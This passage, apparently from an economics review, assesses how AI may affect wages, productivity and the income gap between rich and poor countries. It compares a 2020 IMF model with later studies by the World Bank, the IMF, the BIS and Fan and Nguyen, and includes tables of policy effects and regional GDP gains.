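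They changed their view because of experiments in which some people did a task with a GPT model, the kind behind ChatGPT, and others did it without one. The model made people much more productive at writing, legal analysis and programming, and the least skilled participants gained most. Earlier researchers had mostly expected machines to take over routine tasks and replace unskilled workers.

Berg and colleagues suggested that AI might act as a "tireless universal tutor and expert programming assistant" in developing economies. But they thought poor access to data and expertise, and gaps in technology, could still widen the divergence. They also warned that a few large firms, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, could take a growing share of income as owners of the leading systems. The 2020 model had left out such market power.

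The article covers the effect on poor countries in a few sentences and has no model behind them, so it weakens the 2020 forecast without replacing it. The "least skilled" people in the experiments also differ from the unskilled workers in the 2020 paper. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, point out that the larger gains go to less skilled workers "within a given setting". In one call centre, for instance, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average, and by more for inexperienced agents. This is good evidence that AI can narrow gaps between people who do the same job, but it reveals little about the gap between a call-centre agent and a farm labourer, or between rich and poor countries.

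### Tax cuts, infrastructure or education

A month after the article, Papageorgiou and four co-authors published *Searching for Wage Growth* (Berg, Buffie and colleagues, 2024). They kept the older assumption that robots compete with unskilled workers, and modelled which policies raise pay in that case. They acknowledged that systems like ChatGPT might work differently from the robots in their model.

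The model describes the United States. The government takes 1.5 percent of GDP from transfers to skilled workers and owners of capital. It can use this money to cut the effective tax rate on corporate profits from 27 to 20 percent, or to invest in infrastructure or higher education. The table gives the long-run effects. In the "traditional" economy, firms can swap workers for robots no more easily than they swap other inputs (every elasticity is 1). In the "robot" economy, σ between robots and unskilled workers is 3.

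| Policy | Unskilled pay, traditional | Unskilled pay, robot | Skilled pay, robot | GDP, traditional | GDP, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax cut | +4.0% | +2.1% | +5.0% | +4.0% | +5.0% |
| Infrastructure, 10% return | +7.7% | +6.2% | +8.5% | +7.7% | +8.5% |
| Infrastructure, 15% return | +10.6% | +8.5% | +11.7% | +10.6% | +11.7% |
| Higher education | +40.6% | +31.0% | −12.0% | +5.4% | +10.0% |

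A tax cut encourages firms to invest, but in the robot economy they put some of the money into machines that compete with unskilled workers. Infrastructure also attracts robots, but it makes every worker more productive. Education turns unskilled workers into skilled ones, so the remaining unskilled workers are scarcer and earn more, while skilled workers are more plentiful and earn less. Robots reduce education's benefit to unskilled pay, because firms can use them in place of the missing unskilled workers, but they nearly double its benefit to GDP.

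The tax cut does even worse when the other elasticities are 0.5 instead of 1, which is closer to the authors' own estimates. Unskilled pay then rises by only 0.3 percent, and by 0.1 percent in the first ten years. With σ at 5, it falls by 1.2 percent.

Berg and colleagues ranked the policies by their effect on welfare, and infrastructure beat the tax cut in every case. Education usually came last in the traditional economy. In the robot economy it often came first, depending on how much weight the government gives to the future and to the poor. With the other elasticities at 0.5, education overtakes infrastructure once the government discounts the future at less than about 4.5 percent a year, compared with 6 percent for savers in the model. With those elasticities at 1, infrastructure stays ahead unless the government also gives extra weight to the incomes of the poor. Berg, Buffie and colleagues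 (2025) reported the same overall ranking in *Searching for Wage Growth*, published in the *Review of Economic Dynamics*.

The follow-up paper also has a new estimate of σ. Using American data for 1967 to 2020, the authors estimated the elasticity between information technology and routine labour at 2.54, and found that it had risen over recent decades. This is above the value of about 2.2 at which unskilled workers in the rich country lose out in the 2020 model with two skill levels. But the estimate comes from a different production function, so it can't be applied directly to that model. The authors also reported that the data failed a standard test for whether two trending series are really related. The narrow margin of error, from 2.46 to 2.63, therefore probably makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

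Little of the policy ranking applies to a low-income country. About half the workers in the American model are skilled, and the extra spending on education eventually moves a quarter of the unskilled workforce into skilled jobs. In the 2020 paper's model of a poor country, only 2 percent of workers are skilled. Raising the number of skilled workers by a quarter would move half a percent of the workforce into skilled jobs, far too few to make unskilled workers scarce.

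Robots would also matter much less in a poor country. If their share of national income is 0.02 percent instead of 4 percent, the follow-up model's equations give almost the same results as for the traditional economy, where education usually ranks last. That would favour infrastructure, unless the return to education is much higher there than the 7 percent used for the United States. A poor country's government may also not have transfers to the well-off worth 1.5 percent of GDP to redirect.

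### Whose work AI does

The World Bank (2026) estimated in its *World Development Report* that generative AI puts 14.2 percent of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income countries. It also estimated that AI could make workers meaningfully more productive in 18.7 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2 percent in developing ones. These figures are estimates of what AI could do to existing jobs, not counts of jobs it has eliminated or improved.

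The 2020 model also implies more automation in rich countries, but only because wages are higher there. In the model, both countries have the same kinds of work, but in reality the mix of jobs differs a great deal. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, cite estimates that AI could strongly affect up to 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. More people in low-income countries do farm and manual work, and a language model can't do physical tasks such as harvesting cassava, whatever the wage.

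The World Bank's second pair of figures fits the 2020 results less well. At σ = 3, the poor country in the 2020 model gains almost nothing from better robots, yet the World Bank sees nearly as much potential for AI to help workers in developing countries as in rich ones. Developing countries may not be able to use that potential, however.

Data on how people use AI also cast doubt on the idea that it mainly does unskilled work. Fan and Nguyen found that professionals make up 23 percent of American workers but account for 84 percent of the time AI saves. In Tanzania, where fewer than 5 percent of workers are professionals, almost all of the time saved is among the highest-paid workers.

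The 2020 paper's most pessimistic result, the permanent fall in the poor country's GDP, depends on machines replacing unskilled workers and not skilled ones. Fan and Nguyen's data make that assumption look doubtful for chatbots, though it may still be right for machines in factories and warehouses. But Fan and Nguyen did not settle whether saving a lawyer two hours makes the lawyer more valuable or means the firm needs fewer lawyers.

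### Where the gains arise

Fan and Nguyen also estimated how much AI is already worth in different countries. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes data on samples of about a million conversations, sorted by occupational task and, more recently, by country. Fan and Nguyen used five samples from January 2025 to February 2026. For each task, they multiplied the hours that AI saves by the local wage for the relevant occupation, then scaled the result up to cover other AI services.

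For 86 countries, they valued the time saved at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP. The gap between rich and poor countries was very large:

| Country group | Value of time saved, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| High-income | 4.2% |
| Middle-income | about 0.6% |
| Low-income | 0.1% |

The total is rough, because other assumptions about the size of the AI market give figures from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, and the estimates of hours saved come from Claude itself. The data leave out China and most business use through direct software connections. The method also assumes that Claude has the same market share everywhere, so it would exaggerate the gap if people in poor countries mostly use other chatbots. But such errors would have to be very large to explain a gap of about 40 to 1.

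One might expect a gap of that size from the 2020 model, in which robots' share of income is about 13 times as high in the rich country as in the poor one at σ = 2, and about 200 times as high at σ = 3. But the two measures differ, because the value of the time AI saves is not the same as what AI's owners earn. Low wages are also only one possible reason for low AI use.

Fan and Nguyen found that richer countries get more value from AI relative to their GDP, but that this link disappears after accounting for other differences, especially regulatory readiness for AI and the size of the service sector. This seems to count against wages as the main cause, but regulatory readiness and income rise together so closely that the data can't really separate their effects.

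Cerutti and colleagues looked ahead instead, using a large IMF model of the world economy. They assumed that AI raises TFP in each region according to a simple rule:

TFP gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness, relative to the benchmark country) × access

Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could strongly affect. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access means being able to get the chips, data and other technology that AI needs, and in the main scenarios every region has full access. Because economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity, the authors ran a high case and a low one. GDP after ten years is higher by the following amounts:

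| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Other emerging markets | 3.0 to 3.2% | 1.0 to 1.1% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every region gains, while in the 2020 model the poor country's GDP could fall. The divergence is also much smaller. If American GDP per person starts at 15 times that of a low-income country, as in the 2020 paper, the high case raises the ratio to about 15.4 in ten years. In the 2020 model, the ratio rises to 20.8 in the long run at σ = 3.

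When the authors halved access for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China, those countries' gains fell by about one percentage point on average. In that scenario, the United States gained more than three times as much as low-income countries. Better preparedness narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Both IMF models predict divergence, but the model by Cerutti and colleagues does so for a different reason than the 2020 paper's. It does not consider whether machines replace workers, and wages do not affect how much a region benefits from AI. Poor countries gain less because Cerutti and colleagues assumed a smaller rise in their productivity, based on their jobs and preparedness. That assumption may well be realistic, but the result does not test whether cheap labour keeps machines out.

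*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), examines actual output growth in 16 industries across 56 economies between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Industries that rely on knowledge and skilled labour gained most from AI, and the gains were larger in countries that scored well on the IMF's preparedness index. Advanced economies therefore benefited more on average. The pattern held after the study accounted for robot use, so it seems to reflect something other than the factory automation behind the 2020 estimates of σ.

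One year is a short time for a new technology to show up in national output. Knowledge-based industries in well-prepared countries may also have grown faster in 2023 for other reasons, such as the recovery from the pandemic. The newer studies are also not fully independent of one another. The BIS study and Cerutti and colleagues both rely on the IMF's preparedness index, and Fan and Nguyen took their measure of regulatory readiness from it. If the index partly measures how rich a country is, the effects of preparedness reported in all three could be effects of income.

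### Where the money goes

The 2020 model predicted that savings would leave poor countries to pay for machines in rich ones. Evidence for this would be poor countries lending more abroad and investing less at home as returns rose elsewhere. Heavy spending on AI in rich countries wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because even in the model, the rich country's boom is almost as large when it can't borrow from the poor country.

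In Papageorgiou's follow-up model, capital does move into a rich country. In one run, the United States spends more on infrastructure and attracts new foreign money worth up to 11 percent of its GDP, while its interest rate rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points. But Berg and colleagues assumed that foreign lenders would be this willing to lend. Their model includes no poor country, so it can't show whether any of the money would come from one.

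Cerutti and colleagues found that money would, on balance, move the other way. In their simulations, AI raises productivity in rich countries' services that are hard to trade across borders, such as education and health care. These services become cheaper, and rich countries' currencies lose value in real terms. This makes their exports more competitive, which improves their trade balance by more than the extra investment in AI worsens it. A country whose balance with the rest of the world improves is lending more abroad or borrowing less, so rich countries can invest more in AI without drawing savings away from poor ones.

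The two models give different results largely because they include different things. The basic 2020 model has a single good that both countries make, so it has no untraded services that could become cheaper and no exchange rate that could adjust. The later model has both, but it leaves out foreign ownership of firms. It therefore can't show whether multinational companies would build fewer factories in poor countries, which is another way those countries could lose investment. Both results come from simulations rather than data on actual investment flows.

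### What sub-Saharan Africa could gain

Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, estimated for the IMF that AI could raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2 to 2.1 percent over the next decade. The low end reflects present conditions, when few people use AI, many work in farming, and electricity, internet access and skills are in short supply. The high end requires much faster adoption and better infrastructure. With the strongest effects, GDP could be about 4 percent higher after ten years.

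The range suggests that policy could make roughly a tenfold difference to the productivity gain. The 2020 model gives much less reason to expect direct benefits from AI. In that model, cheap labour keeps robots out of the poor country, so removing practical barriers to buying them would change very little. A better power grid would still help if it raised overall productivity.

Which account fits better probably depends on what the AI does. A machine that replaces a low-paid worker has to cost less than that worker, but advice on when to plant doesn't have to meet that test if no one was giving it before. Schindler and colleagues reported that AI advice for farmers, some of it sent by text message to ordinary phones, had already raised crop yields and incomes by 10 percent or more in some cases. They also reported early successes in health care and education. The region has skipped a stage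 of technology before, largely adopting mobile phones without building many fixed lines. These uses of AI are closer to the tutor that Berg and colleagues described in 2023 than to the robots of the 2020 paper.

The World Bank argued that developing countries should start by adopting small, low-cost AI tools and adapting them to local conditions, and that they don't need large models or big data centres. But even a low-cost AI tutor needs power and usually a connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access.
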